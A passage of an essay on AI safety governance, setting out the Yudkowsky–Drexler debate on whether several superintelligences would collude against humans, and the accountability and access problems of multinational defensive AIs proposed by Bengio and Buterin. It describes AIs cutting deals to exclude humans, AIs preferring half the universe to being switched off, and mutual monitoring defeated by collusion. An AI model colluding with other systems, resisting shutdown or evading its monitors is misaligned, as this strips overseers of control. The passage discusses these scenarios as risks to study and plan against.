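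Yudkowsky replied to the 2022 essay that it would be arrogant to expect 20 superintelligences not to cooperate if they could all do better by cooperating. He didn't think they would need similar goals to do so. Two AIs might want to use the universe in different ways, but each would prefer half of it to being switched off. He argued that the AIs could predict one another's reasoning well enough to make a deal, and that they would leave humans out because humans couldn't make such predictions.

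*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* similarly argues that AIs with different goals could still unite against humans, despite the hope that they would have no loyalty to one another and that humans could reward them for betraying their partners. An AI would also find it hard to believe a promise of reward from people who might later switch it off.

Some critics argue that dividing an AI into services won't help, because one of the services will have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous by itself. Drexler answers that his case against collusion is separate from the services model. He says it depends on how people arrange the systems and does not assume any limit on intelligence.

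The two men also disagree about the burden of proof. Drexler says he needs only one arrangement that prevents collusion, so critics can't refute him by describing others that would fail. Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but asks what those AIs could do to stop a stronger one six months later. AIs that watch one another for lies also have to become good at thinking about deception, so he would rather have a single AI that thought only about nanotechnology, with an alarm that sounded if it began to think about minds.

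Drexler's argument is strongest for a laboratory that asks sealed systems to review a design, because the people there can control what each system knows and whom it can contact. Guardians in different countries would have to warn one another quickly, cooperate repeatedly and share a picture of the threat, and most of these conditions make collusion easier. Operators also could not check whether another country had quietly replaced its diverse AIs with copies of one good model.

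### Who answers for a guardian with many operators

In a hypothetical case, a Canadian laboratory in Bengio's network trains a defensive AI. The umbrella organisation approves it, and the Japanese government uses it against a rogue AI that has spread to computers in Kenya. The defence succeeds but also shuts down a hospital in Nairobi, and several patients die. Much of the evidence is secret. The laboratory can say that it didn't choose the target, the government can say that it used an approved system, and the umbrella organisation can say that the fault was in the laboratory's code.

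Bengio's proposed multilateral checks and balances are mainly meant to stop a company or a member government from taking over the laboratories. The Kenyan patients' families need something different. The government that switched on the defence could pay them compensation at once, then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Independent judges with access to the secret evidence could decide the dispute. Kenya would have to agree to the rules beforehand, which would also give it a chance to refuse some kinds of intervention.

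Countries without a laboratory would depend on the generosity of those that had one. Bengio says the network should share some of its safety methods with the whole world. It could not share everything without revealing its defences to attackers, so some countries would have to trust a shield they were not allowed to inspect. He also warns that if governments allow only a few laboratories to work on the most dangerous AI, whoever controls those laboratories may become too powerful, a risk that a small network of approved guardians would also create.

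Buterin's approach requires less trust because people could run much of the protection themselves, but they would have to pay for it. Clean air in a school or bus protects everyone there, including people who could not afford a filter, while a personal AI helps only those with a suitable device. Buterin supports public AI projects partly for this reason. Poorer countries would probably still get the best defences last, and a pathogen that spread there could reach everyone else.

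Protection is hardest to arrange for people whose own government is the danger. A dictator might accept the network's safety methods to protect himself from a rogue AI, and still use AI surveillance on everyone else. A personal AI that acted in its user's interests could help people detect official lies, but the government could ban it or imprison anyone who had one. Drexler's scheme leaves the choice of plans to humans but doesn't specify which humans, and in a dictatorship they would probably be the dictator's officials. Bengio's laboratories could protect these people only by acting inside the country without its government's consent, which the government might well treat as an attack.
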